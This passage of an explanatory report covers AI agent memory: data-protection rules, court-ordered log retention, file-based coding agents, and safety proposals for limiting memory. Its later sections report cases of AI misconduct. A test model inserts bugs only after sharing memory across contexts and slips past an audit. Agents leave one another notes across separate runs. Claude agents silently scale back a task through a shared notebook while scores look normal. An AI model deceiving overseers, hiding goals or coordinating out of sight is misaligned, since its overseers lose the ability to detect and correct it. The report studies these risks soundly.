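The GDPR protects "natural persons", meaning human beings, in the processing of their data (Article 1). It does not limit what an AI system may pursue or for how long. Suppose the bakery's agent keeps this note: "Mill A quotes 62 cents a kilo and delivers on Tuesdays; ring Marta back on the 14th." Marta's name and the appointment are personal data, and the agent's operator should delete them when it no longer needs them. The price and the delivery day concern a company, so the operator can keep them indefinitely.

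*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), does not cover agents that process no personal data, such as a group of agents that look for anomalies in stock-market figures. Such a system could keep every strategy it had tried in memory for ten years without raising a question under the GDPR.

The boundary is less clear in a consumer assistant. Notes in the owner's personal account may count as data about her because they record what she is planning. If so, she could have them erased. But that right belongs to her, and she wants the search to continue. The GDPR lets her stop a project she dislikes, but it doesn't stop one she has forgotten unless the company decides its purpose has ended.

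### What regulators have said about memory

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in the UK, published a report on AI agents in January 2026. It warned that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow open-ended tasks, and that complicated systems make it harder for people to exercise their rights. It also listed the concentration of personal information in personal assistants as a new risk. Two law firms' summaries of the report highlight risks to an agent's memory. Lewis Silkin (2026) warns that wrong information there could undermine accuracy at scale, and Slaughter and May warns that attackers could plant false information. The legal blog Inside Privacy points out that the ICO did not intend the report as formal guidance.

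The AEPD's guide, published in February 2026, is more detailed. It starts from the premise that if an agent books an employee's business trip, the data-protection analysis should be the same as if an office assistant or a travel agency had booked it. The guide then examines what agents add, and memory is one of the main additions.

The AEPD distinguishes working memory, which the agent uses to do its job, from the logs that people use to manage the agent. It advises organisations to consider dividing working memory by task, case and user. Otherwise, a password supplied for one purpose may be available to the agent during another task that requires a password. It also advises strict retention periods, automatic expiry of unused entries, searches for credentials the agent no longer needs, and reminders that force people to clean out the memory periodically.

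It also recommends that, for some tasks, persistent memory should be off by default or that users should be able to turn it off. A footnote distinguishes this from telling the agent in a prompt to ignore what it has stored. Such an instruction leaves the entries in place for the next session, and the model might not follow it.

Between them, the two regulators recommend or discuss versions of all four measures. Their reasons are mostly privacy and accuracy, though the AEPD also cites security when it wants to keep malicious instructions from persisting. The AEPD worries about how much agents do by themselves, but it deals with that mainly through permission. For example, it suggests that people approve payments and other irreversible actions, and that organisations allow less autonomy where the risk is higher. Its advice on expiring unused entries would, like Copilot's timer, leave an active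 project's entries in place.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of those logs. Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge handling the dispute in New York, at first refused to order OpenAI to keep them all.

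Wang changed her mind on 13 May 2025. *Order* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. In a letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) objected that it would have to disregard its legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people.

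OpenAI argued that it still had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang rejected this argument on 16 May, in a second *Order* (2025). She imagined a user who had used ChatGPT to get round the newspaper's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to erase the evidence. If such people were more likely to delete their chats, the remaining chats would be a misleading sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 26 June, calling this a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025).

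The order applied to users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the exceptions. The court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI said that the education version was also unaffected. The order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers.

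Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang described the order as "not forever" at the same hearing. It lasted about four and a half months. In October the two sides agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty under the order as of 26 September 2025, and the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved this in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed website domains, wherever the users were.

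Suppose the bakery owner deleted a chat about selling her business on 1 June 2025. OpenAI would normally have erased it by 1 July, but under the order it kept a copy, although the chat had disappeared from her account. The October agreement released OpenAI from keeping the copy if she lived in France, but not if she lived in Ohio. Turning memory off beforehand would have made no difference, because the order concerned conversation logs, not the memory feature.

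Deletion is therefore a promise by the company, and a court can override it. OpenAI's policy already made an exception for data it has to keep for legal or security reasons. Never recording something is a stronger protection, as the zero-retention customers found, but someone who wants an assistant to remember her can hardly choose it.

Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company has deleted or kept what it should. In a motion for sanctions on 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) alleged that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the court ordered it to stop. This is one side's claim, but the dispute shows that even opponents with lawyers and court-ordered access to evidence can spend over a year arguing about what a company erased.

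Courts can also order a company to hand over chats that users have not deleted. In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million logs with identifying details removed (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it complied, with controls to limit copying and printing.

The preserved chats had little bearing on agency, however. OpenAI put them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and only to meet legal obligations. ChatGPT could not use them in later sessions, unlike the leftover data in Jarin and colleagues' audit.

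### Logs that the agent cannot read

Some laws require companies to keep records of what an AI system did. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment, education or access to essential services, to log events automatically (Article 12). Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

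These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed on 29 July that the change was in force.

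An agent that ranks job applicants for the bakery's second shop would probably count as high-risk, unlike one that only looks for flour. Suppose it rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028, and he asks for his data to be erased on 1 February. The owner has to keep the log until at least 10 July so that someone can check whether the agent treated him fairly. The GDPR's exception for legal duties lets her refuse to erase it until then. The exception doesn't cover the agent's working memory, so she should delete his application from there if she no longer needs it.

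Even where the law settles which copy stays, deleting a user's data can still conflict with keeping a record that explains the agent's decisions. A log without names or details may be too thin to explain a decision, while a complete log preserves everything the user thought she had deleted. The AEPD therefore treats logs as a safeguard, because they allow audits, and as a risk, because they can become surveillance of the people who use the agent. It advises keeping only the essentials, replacing names with codes and setting an expiry date for logs too. It also recommends that a component shared by many tasks, such as the language model, should not record the content of prompts. Each task would keep its own log instead, so that no single log collects information about the same people across all the tasks.

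The usual compromise, mentioned in the first section, is a log that people can read but the agent cannot. Suppose the recruitment agent's memory has a hard expiry of 28 days and its log lasts six months. The agent's horizon stays at 28 days if it has no access to the log or any other channel, but becomes at least six months if it can open the log. Either way, an inspector can still find out in June what the agent did in January. The applicant benefits less, since his data still exists and a court could order the company to keep it for longer.

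The separation can also fail if whoever reads the log passes information from it back to the agent. The AEPD suggests using some agents to monitor others. A monitor that only stops the recruitment agent when something looks wrong passes on very little. But if the monitor reads the January log and advises the agent in June on which of its earlier methods worked, the agent receives information from a session months earlier, and the 28-day limit no longer holds.

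## Coding agents that keep a project going through files

Software work is a good test of whether a long project needs a memory feature. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write programs, run them and fix the errors. Some jobs are far too big for one session, but developers keep them going for days or weeks with ordinary files, because each session can read what earlier sessions left in the project's folder.

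### How one session hands over to the next

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a method for keeping a coding project going through files. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools and first instructions and starts each session. Anthropic compares the problem of continuing work across sessions to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no knowledge of the previous shift.

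Anthropic's engineers found that even Opus 4.5, a leading coding model at the time, did badly when run in a loop with a one-line request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". The agent could summarise its conversation whenever the context filled up, so in theory it could have worked indefinitely. In practice it often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that many features worked and declare the project finished.

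The earlier failure happens because the agent has no record of its progress, and the later one because it has no record of the goal. Anthropic supplied both records by giving the first session a different prompt from all the others. That session writes a script for starting the app, a log called claude-progress.txt, and a first entry in Git, which stores every saved version of a project's files. It also expands the user's request into a list of features. The list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200, such as a user typing a question, pressing Enter and seeing a reply. Each feature had test steps and was initially marked "failing". The conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) reports in its notes on a talk about the method that the engineers kept the list in JSON, a strict data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it.

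Every later session follows the same routine. *How Effective Harnesses Keep Long‑Running AI Agents Productive*, by ZhiKe AI, reproduces a sample session in which the agent checks which folder it is in, then reads the progress file and the feature list. It picks one unfinished feature, builds it, saves the change to the version history, adds a note for the next session and ends. Anthropic asks the agent to leave the code clean enough for another developer to start new work without tidying it first. In Anthropic's demonstration, each such session takes 5 to 15 minutes and a whole app takes many hours.

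Suppose the bakery owner's web developer uses this method to build an online ordering site. On Monday a session finishes the calendar for choosing a collection day, marks it as passing and notes that the calendar still offers Sundays, when the shop is closed. On Thursday another session reads the note and removes the Sundays without needing any memory of Monday's session.

None of this requires much technology. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani estimates that a developer can build a working version in an evening with "a bash script and a JSON file" (a bash script is a short list of commands for the computer). He thinks most of what Google and Anthropic have added makes the pattern easier to recover, secure and monitor. Anthropic has since observed that other developers developed similar methods, including one called "Ralph Wiggum" that uses scripts to keep an agent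 working.

Developers even empty the context on purpose. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early when it detected that its context was nearly full. The engineers added resets to the harness so that the model could continue with an empty context. When files hold the record of a project, starting with an empty context no longer hinders long work and may help it. Anthropic warns that fixes like this become outdated as models improve, so the routine will probably change, but better models are unlikely to need the files more than Sonnet 4.5 did.

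### Nearly 2,000 sessions on one compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a much larger project. He had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler from scratch for the programming language C. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, the agents produced a 100,000-line compiler at a cost of just under $20,000.

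The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites. However, the programs it produces run slowly, and it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and thought it looked like "a competent textbook implementation" (quoted by Willison in *The Claude C Compiler*).

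The average session cost about $10 and used a million input tokens and 70,000 output tokens. If all 16 agents worked around the clock, the average session lasted a little under three hours. The project ran for two weeks, but a typical instance of Claude had to keep track of the work for no longer than about an afternoon.

The project had all four things the first section listed for work across sessions. A prompt file gave every session the same goal and instructions to split the problem into small pieces, work out what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect. The agents recorded progress in a shared Git repository, where Carlini had told them to keep detailed guides and progress files up to date. To avoid duplicating work, an agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a folder of current tasks, then deleted the file when it finished. An agent stuck on a bug often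 kept a list of failed approaches.

When a session ended, a loop immediately started the next one in a fresh container, which is an isolated, disposable copy of a computer's working environment. Carlini also let the agents act without asking for approval. The containers and the lack of internet access made this less risky.

No agent was in charge of the others. Each session chose its own task, usually what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. He set the overall goal, but the agents made thousands of smaller decisions about how to reach it, which is a fair amount of agency by the report's definition.

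Carlini still played a large part. He says he spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that let the agents work out what to do without him. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's changes. Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and the remaining files with Claude's compiler, so that each agent had different bugs to work on.

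A C compiler also suits this approach unusually well, because programmers have written large test suites for C compilers and an agent can compare its results with GCC's at any time. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can use files to keep a project going for weeks when software can check each step, but weaker evidence about projects like the search for flour, where no test can show that a supplier is about to go out of business.

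### What would have ended the project

Deleting the memory store would have made almost no difference to Carlini's compiler, because the project almost certainly ran for two weeks without using a memory feature. Claude Code keeps its memory notes in a folder on the user's machine, and each of Carlini's sessions began in a new container, where that folder would have been empty.

By the horizon test, the project's horizon was unlimited, because the shared repository has no end date and every session could read and write it. An expiry date on the notes would not have changed this. If someone had deleted the progress files, the next session could have worked out how far the project had got from the code and the failing tests, then carried on, though it would have taken longer to get started. Git also keeps earlier versions of every file, so a deleted note remains in the history unless someone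 rewrites that history.

Carlini's harness discarded each session's container, but the project continued because the agent had already copied its work to the shared repository. Wiping the repository and every copy of it would have ended the project, but it would also have destroyed the compiler. The main difficulty with expiry in software work is that the same files are both the agent's record and the product. A company can delete an assistant's notes about a customer without losing anything it sells.

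Taking away write access would also have worked, because every session would have started from the same repository and its work would have been lost when it ended. OpenAI's sample settings file for Codex lists read-only as the default mode for the commands the agent runs. Even in the mode that allows changes to the project folder, network access is off unless the user turns it on. Read-only mode suits an agent that reviews code or answers questions about it. An agent that writes a compiler needs to write files, so the developer has to grant the access that also lets its work carry over between sessions.

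A middle option is to let an agent only open pull requests, as with GitHub Copilot. This controls what reaches customers but does less to interrupt the project, because the next session can normally read a pull request that is still awaiting approval and build on it.

The third and easiest way to stop the project is to stop starting sessions. Carlini's loop had no end condition, but an agent once ended its own loop by accidentally shutting down the program that ran it. Anyone with control of the computer could have done the same on purpose at any time, without knowing anything about what the agents had stored.

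A spending cap has a similar effect. The project cost about $1,400 a day, so a $5,000 cap would have ended it after about three and a half days. OpenAI is developing a setting that gives a Codex run a fixed token budget, though it is off by default. Such a budget would limit a project only if it covered all the runs together, since a loop like Carlini's keeps starting new ones.

The goal also affects when the work ends. Anthropic's list of 200 features provides an end point, when every feature passes, while Carlini's instruction to continue until the compiler was perfect sets no clear one. Carlini's project ran into the limits of Opus 4.6, and new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked before. Because the limit came from the model and not the method, a stronger model with the same files could go further.

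Sessions can also communicate through places nobody intended for that. In July 2026, according to an August investigation by the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI agents in supposedly separate test runs left one another notes on an improvised message board. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a harmful goal could pass from one session to a later one. Screening the agents' notes reduced the effect and removing the memory tool reduced it further, but neither ended it. The experimenters induced the goals themselves, so the study is evidence of what could happen if an agent had such a goal, not of how often agents do.

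### Memory kept as text files

There is now little difference between a memory feature and a folder of files. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a component for developers who build their own agents, is a directory in which Claude can create, read, update and delete files that last from one session to the next. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw (an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer) also store their memories as text, which users can open in an ordinary text editor.

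| Agent | Default | What a new session loads | When old notes go | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | On | The first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file, whichever comes first | No automatic expiry | Read, edit or delete any file |
| Codex | Off | Memories, plus up to 32,768 bytes of instructions that people wrote | After 30 days without use | Read the files, but OpenAI advises against relying on edits by hand |
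| OpenClaw | On | Main files, up to 20,000 characters each and 60,000 in all, plus notes from the last two days | No automatic expiry | Read, edit or delete any file |

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that people using Claude Code write a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions such as which tests to run before saving a change. Claude also writes its own notes when it judges that something would be useful in a later conversation. An index called MEMORY.md points to separate files on subjects such as debugging, which Claude opens only when it needs them. Each repository has its own folder of notes, which stays on one machine.

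The size limits affect what Claude sees at the start of a session, not how much it can keep. A 25 KB index is about 6,000 tokens, a small share of a modern context window, but one line in it can point to a task list of any length, which Claude can then open. OpenClaw's limits work the same way. If a file is too long, the software loads a shortened copy, warns the agent, and leaves the original intact.

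Anthropic also says that Claude treats all these files as context, not binding rules. If the bakery's developer wrote "stop work on the ordering site after 1 April" in CLAUDE.md, Claude would probably comply, but the line would be a request, not a hard expiry. For a rule that must hold whatever the model does, Anthropic recommends a hook, a script that the software runs automatically at a fixed point, or settings that block particular tools and commands. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* similarly suggests that a note about a temporary constraint should include when the constraint lapses. It warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and leaves enforcement to approvals, sandboxes (restricted environments for running code) and scheduled tasks.

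By default, Claude Code deletes records of past sessions at startup once they are more than 30 days old, according to *Memory & Context*, an independent guide to its settings. The notes and the repository have no such limit, so information saved there can outlast the session records.

Codex comes closest to having an expiry rule. OpenAI's *Memories* describes a background process that turns finished conversations into memory files and removes secrets such as passwords. The feature is off until the user enables it, and at launch OpenAI did not offer it in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland. According to *Codex CLI Memories* (Vaughan, 2026), a post for developers who use Codex, the default settings wait until a conversation has been idle for six hours and use only conversations up to 30 days old.

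*The Agent Memory Audit* (Vaughan, 2026) put the default lifetime of an unused memory at 60 days in June, but *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (Vaughan, 2026) put it at 30 days in August. OpenAI may have halved the default between the two posts, or one post may be wrong. Either way, the limit is a renewable expiry, like the one on Copilot's stored facts.

OpenAI tells users to keep any rule that must always apply in an instructions file or the project's own documents, and to treat memories as a helpful extra. VS Code's documentation similarly advises developers to check a local memory note against the code once it has proved stable and useful, then move it into the project's documentation. This is good practice because it lets the whole team see the note, but it also means that the most valuable information tends to end up in the repository, where no expiry rule applies.

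OpenClaw keeps a file about the user, a file of long-term facts and decisions, and a dated file of notes for each day. The daily files remain on disk after two days, and the agent can search them. A background process called dreaming, a term OpenAI also uses, moves material from the daily notes into the long-term file if it scores well enough. One of the tests is how often the agent has recalled the item, so notes about an active project are more likely to be moved than notes about a finished one.

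According to OpenClaw, "there is no hidden state" because the model remembers only what it has saved to disk. This is broadly right, and a much stronger promise than OpenAI or Google could make about ChatGPT or Gemini at the time of Jarin and colleagues' audit. However, the dreaming process keeps its list of candidates for promotion in a database, so a user who reads only the text files sees the memories that were promoted but not everything under consideration.

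OpenClaw can import memory files from Codex and Claude Code, leaving the originals in place. Codex's limit on unused memories does not apply to the imported copies, which stay in OpenClaw's searchable notes until someone deletes them. The agent can also create a "standing intent", an instruction that waits for a particular event. The memory system stores the intent and can also supply part of its trigger. The user can ask for a list of these intents and cancel them.

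Restricting OpenClaw's access to its own folder limits what it keeps. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw condenses the older messages, but it normally reminds the agent to save anything important first. The standard version of this feature skips the reminder in sessions with read-only access to the folder.

### Whether owners read the files

Plain text is the easiest form of memory on the market to inspect. An owner can read the stored memory itself instead of relying on a separate summary page, and if the file is in a Git repository, she can also see when each line changed. Some safety researchers argue that readable memory makes agents safer. Plain text is also the form used for the longest projects, so the projects with the most to check have the records that are easiest to open.

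Nobody seems to have measured how often owners open these files, and the indirect evidence is not encouraging. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code lists only a few common problems with memory, and one is "I don't know what auto memory saved". The solution it gives is a single command that opens the folder. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who are comfortable with text files, and it shows a message on screen whenever Claude writes to memory. If some of them still don't know what it has saved, users of ordinary assistants are unlikely to do better.

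Vaughan reports that a team's memory files can grow to hundreds of entries over weeks and months of use. If nobody reviews them, outdated facts remain, conventions from one project turn up in another, and the agent increasingly trusts its stored preferences over the evidence in the code. Vaughan recommends an audit every 90 days. That is probably realistic for a busy team, but a mistaken entry could affect the agent's work for three months before anyone looked at it. AAIF similarly notes that a file can stay readable while its contents become harder to trust, as old decisions, debugging notes and guesses accumulate alongside current guidance.

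Claude Code and Codex keep their memories in the user's home folder by default, outside the repository. Colleagues who review changes to the project therefore never see these notes, and each developer is the only likely reader of her own. Changes to a progress file in the repository, however, can appear next to the code in the same review. A company that wants people to read what its agents pass on would do better to keep the notes in the repository than in a memory folder.

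Long projects also produce too much to read. Carlini notes that anyone can read the compiler's version history and see the agents claim their tasks. If each of the 2,000 sessions left one update and a reader spent five minutes on each, she would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to check a project that took two weeks. She could read a sample instead, or ask another model to summarise the notes, though with a summary she would be relying on a model's account of what other models had done.

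Carlini, whose job used to be finding security holes in companies' products, is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. He writes that with an autonomous system, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is finished. Similarly, an owner who sees features turn from failing to passing has little reason to read the notes in the progress file.

The feature list in Anthropic's method is perhaps the best file to review when time is limited. The agent writes this single file before any other work begins, and it defines what counts as finished in every later session. The 200 entries for the claude.ai clone would take an hour or two to read. In a short conversation after the first session, the bakery's owner and her developer could go through the list for the ordering site and strike out a feature she never asked for, such as one that emails every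 past customer. By the fortieth session, the agent might have built that feature, tested it and marked it as passing.

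## Proposals to make memory limits a safety measure

The companies described so far built their memory controls mainly to protect privacy or keep information accurate. A few AI safety researchers have asked how an agent's memory would have to work for people to stay in control of it. Some want agents to forget more, and others want agents to keep their plans where people can read them.

### Four principles for agents that remember their past

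Chad DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, looks at agents with episodic memory, which is memory of events in one's own past. A person uses it to recall a trip to Paris, but not to know that Paris is the capital of France. For an agent, it would be a record of what it did, when and where.

DeChant starts from research on people. Patients with damage to the brain regions that support memory have unusual trouble imagining the future, and people with poor episodic memory struggle with open-ended problems. Some psychologists think people remember mainly in order to plan. If agents used their memories the same way, they would plan better and become harder to understand and, in some ways, to control. Human brains are weak evidence about software, but Anthropic's coding agents also lost track of their projects until engineers gave them progress notes.

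One risk is that memory helps an agent deceive people. An agent can deny something without remembering anything, but to keep up a lie through a long plan, it needs to know what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers pressed GPT-4 to do something illegal in a simulation. GPT-4 engaged in strategic deception about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad for its reasoning. The scratchpad held the reasoning for a single task, so this is only indirect evidence about memory that lasts between sessions.

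An agent could also learn from experience when its developers run safety checks, and behave well only then. Anthropic has since shown that its checks can miss a model whose behaviour depends on memory. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes training a test model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several contexts with the same memory file. Anthropic's audit for harmful behaviour missed the model, the first miss in four such exercises, but its monitoring of models at work caught it. Because Anthropic created this behaviour on purpose, the exercise does not show how often it might arise by accident.

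DeChant's other two risks are unwanted retention and unpredictability. Unwanted retention could let someone use a household robot's memory to spy on the rest of the family. As an example of unpredictability, suppose a robot sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. When the owner later asks it to bake, it might walk into the neighbour's flat and take some, because it did not understand that the owner had asked first.

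DeChant also thinks that memory could make agents safer. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, but people could consult its record afterwards to work out why it acted as it did, or to check that a system meant for civilian use had only been used that way. Memory may also be the easiest information to keep from an agent. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, and researchers cannot yet reliably remove knowledge from a model's weights, but the agent's own history is not widely available. This is probably the best reason to limit memory, though it is less convincing for an agent whose history is also in a mailbox or a code repository.

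From this DeChant derives four principles for the design of memory:

| Principle | ChatGPT | Claude | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can interpret the memories | Partly: a written summary, which may omit details | Mostly: short files on individual topics | Mostly: facts with the lines of code that support them |
| Users can add and delete memories | Partly: one fact may be in five places | Mostly: deleting a chat leaves the entries made from it | Partly: repository owners can delete facts, but other contributors can only mark them down |
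| People can separate the memories from the rest of the system | Partly: turning memory off leaves the chats, which may produce new memories | Mostly: users can turn memory off for one chat, or delete a project with its memory | Mostly: owners can switch memory off for a repository |
| The agent cannot edit its memories | No: a background process rewrites them | No: Claude adds and updates entries as it talks | No: agents store, correct and refresh entries |

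All three products break the rule against editing, because each relies on a model to write and revise what it remembers. DeChant proposes the rule because a system rewarded for the performance it reports from memory might find it easier to change the memory than to perform better. DeChant accepts that something has to shape a memory when it is created, but argues that the agent should not change it afterward.

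A strict version of the rule would make these products less accurate. Copilot's agents correct an entry when the code no longer supports it. If they couldn't, the outdated entry would stay until it expired. An agent could instead add a dated correction and leave the old entry for people to see, which is nearly what Git does for coding projects. Besides the memories that the model rewrites, ChatGPT and Claude also keep the chats themselves, which are closer to episodic memory and which the model does not normally change.

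None of the four principles sets an end date, so an agent that met them all could continue the bakery's search for flour for ten years. The principles help limit agency indirectly, by making memory readable and separable from the system, which people need in order to delete a plan from it.

### Values that change after release

Developers test a model before they release it, but an agent with memory keeps learning afterwards. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that this learning can change a system's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what its makers intended. Most of what an agent learns is harmless, such as which folder the reports go in, but some beliefs change how it applies its values. For example, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might conclude that AI agents are a kind of person, save that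 conclusion, and in later sessions weigh the interests of other AIs against those of its user. Herd compares this to a child who becomes vegetarian after learning how people produce meat.

Herd expects developers to add such memory anyway, because an AI worker that cannot learn anything new is hard to employ. Blocking only the beliefs that shift values would be difficult, since an agent acquires them in the same way as useful ones. Herd's evidence was thin. It included stories of ChatGPT claiming to be self-aware and to want to survive, perhaps with the help of its memory feature, but Herd had not looked into this closely.

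Alex Mallen makes a related argument in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A model might adopt a harmful goal in so few sessions that testers would not come across one. Without memory, the goal would disappear when the session ended, but if sessions share a memory, that session could leave a note that later ones read and act on. Goals that involve gaining influence over a long period are especially likely to spread this way, because a system with such a goal has a reason to pass it on. Developers would struggle to test for this in advance, since they would have to reproduce a memory built up over a whole deployment.

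Mallen's countermeasures include splitting memory into independent stores, running some instances without memory, deleting memory periodically and giving instances less context. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent with one shared memory, a harmful note could reach all of them. If the copies were split evenly among 20 separate memories, the note could reach only 50, and with weekly deletion it would last at most seven days. These limits work only if the copies do not also share a code repository or a messaging system, both of which Mallen counts as possible forms of long-term memory.

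However, these limits were not among the measures that Mallen thought could deal with much of the risk without making the model much less useful. Those measures were asking the model itself to look for signs of trouble, repeating safety audits throughout the deployment, and having a copy of the model without memory monitor the one with it. The last is a kind of memory limit, but it applies to the monitor rather than the working agent. Mallen concedes that such a monitor may miss harmful actions that are recognisable only by knowing what the agent remembers.

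In May 2025 Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" and knew of no clear example. There is more evidence now, though none of it shows a deployed system developing a lasting hidden goal through memory. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), Mallen gives an example of an odd trait spreading during deployment: a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. This was alarming but not covert. Das and colleagues' experiments also showed induced harmful goals passing between sessions. Mallen still thinks a consistent, deliberate version is quite unlikely with current models, but now considers it the most plausible way for AI systems to turn against their developers in the near future.

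A decision, rather than a goal, spread in a similar way among Anthropic's own agents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a safety experiment in which Claude looked for new kinds of training data that make models misaligned. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), one agent became uneasy that the task amounted to helping data get past safety monitoring. It decided to stop looking for new methods and only polish existing ones, and recorded this decision in a shared notebook. Later agents did the same. The automatic scores still looked normal, but three days later someone who thought progress was slow found the reason in the notebook.

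Mowshowitz sympathizes somewhat with the refusal and thinks Claude should have been free to make it openly. The later agents may already have had the same doubts, so the case is weak evidence that values can spread through memory. It is better evidence that a few lines of text can turn one session's choice into the policy of several sessions while the usual measurements show nothing wrong.

### The case for readable memory

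The notebook also supports the opposite view, because Anthropic's staff found the problem by reading it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that agents that store their goals and plans in ordinary language are easier to understand and correct. A developer can read and rewrite a goal written in a file, but if the goal is only in the system's weights, she has to infer it from the system's behaviour and retrain the system to change it.

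On this view, memory limits could do harm. An agent that works on a job for weeks has to keep its plan somewhere. If it keeps the plan in a text file, people can search the file and delete lines. If its operator bans the file, the agent still needs the information, and parts of the plan may turn up in code comments, file names or emails, which people don't usually think of as memory. Developers might also turn to forms of memory that people cannot read. Mallen mentions stores of numerical data taken from inside the model, and regular retraining on recent events. The agent could then keep a project going for as long as before, while its overseers would have less to read.

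There is some evidence that text is a good place to look for a model's plans. Anthropic says in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) that if a topic does not appear in the model's written reasoning, the model is probably not thinking about it in any sophisticated way. As long as that remains true, which may not be long, a model has to write in order to make a complicated plan.

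The argument also assumes that someone reads the text. The earlier evidence suggests that users seldom do, and even at Anthropic nobody found the decision in the notebook for three days. An agent's behavior also depends on more than its readable goal. The goal in the file may be "find a cheaper supplier", while a tendency to cut corners comes from training. Mallen adds that it might be easy for models to hide messages in ordinary text for other copies to pick up.

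The log described earlier, which people can read but the agent cannot, would let an operator delete the agent's notes without losing the record. The case for readable memory is therefore a strong argument against banning notes, but a weaker one against giving them an expiry date. A very short expiry might still lead the agent to keep its plans elsewhere, much as a ban would.

### Prohibitions that expire

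Forgetting can make an agent less safe, because it also removes instructions about what not to do. Suppose that on 5 January the bakery owner tells her agent never to contact Mill C, because she is in a legal dispute with the mill. The agent saves this in a memory that keeps entries for 28 days, so the entry expires on 2 February. The task's standing instructions still include finding flour, and Mill C's address is still in the mailbox, so the next session may well write to Mill C.

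Renewable expiry could make this worse. Nothing happens when an agent obeys a prohibition, so the software may not count the prohibition as used. If loading an entry does not restart its timer, the software will tend to delete the prohibitions and keep the plans.

Summarizing memories can lose the same information even when nothing expires. Ding and colleagues warn that condensing a memory can remove the exact name or date that a later action needs, even though the summary still scores well on tests of general recall. For example, a summary could easily turn "Do not contact Mill C until the case closes" into "the owner is careful about suppliers".

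DeChant's principle that users should be able to add memories is part of a solution. Users could add examples of actions that went wrong, which would warn the agent when it began to do something similar. If people keep such warnings and prohibitions in a file that the agent can read but not change, the file need not expire. But this preserves only what somebody thought to write down. If the agent had worked out for itself that an invoice was fraudulent, that finding would expire with the rest of its notes.

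Kasneci and Kasneci suggest a milder measure, suspending memory updates when a long interaction starts to look risky. The agent would keep what it had already stored, including its prohibitions, but could not add to it. An operator could do this while a person investigated. Suspending updates would not end a project whose plan was already in memory.

### What developers rely on in their risk reports

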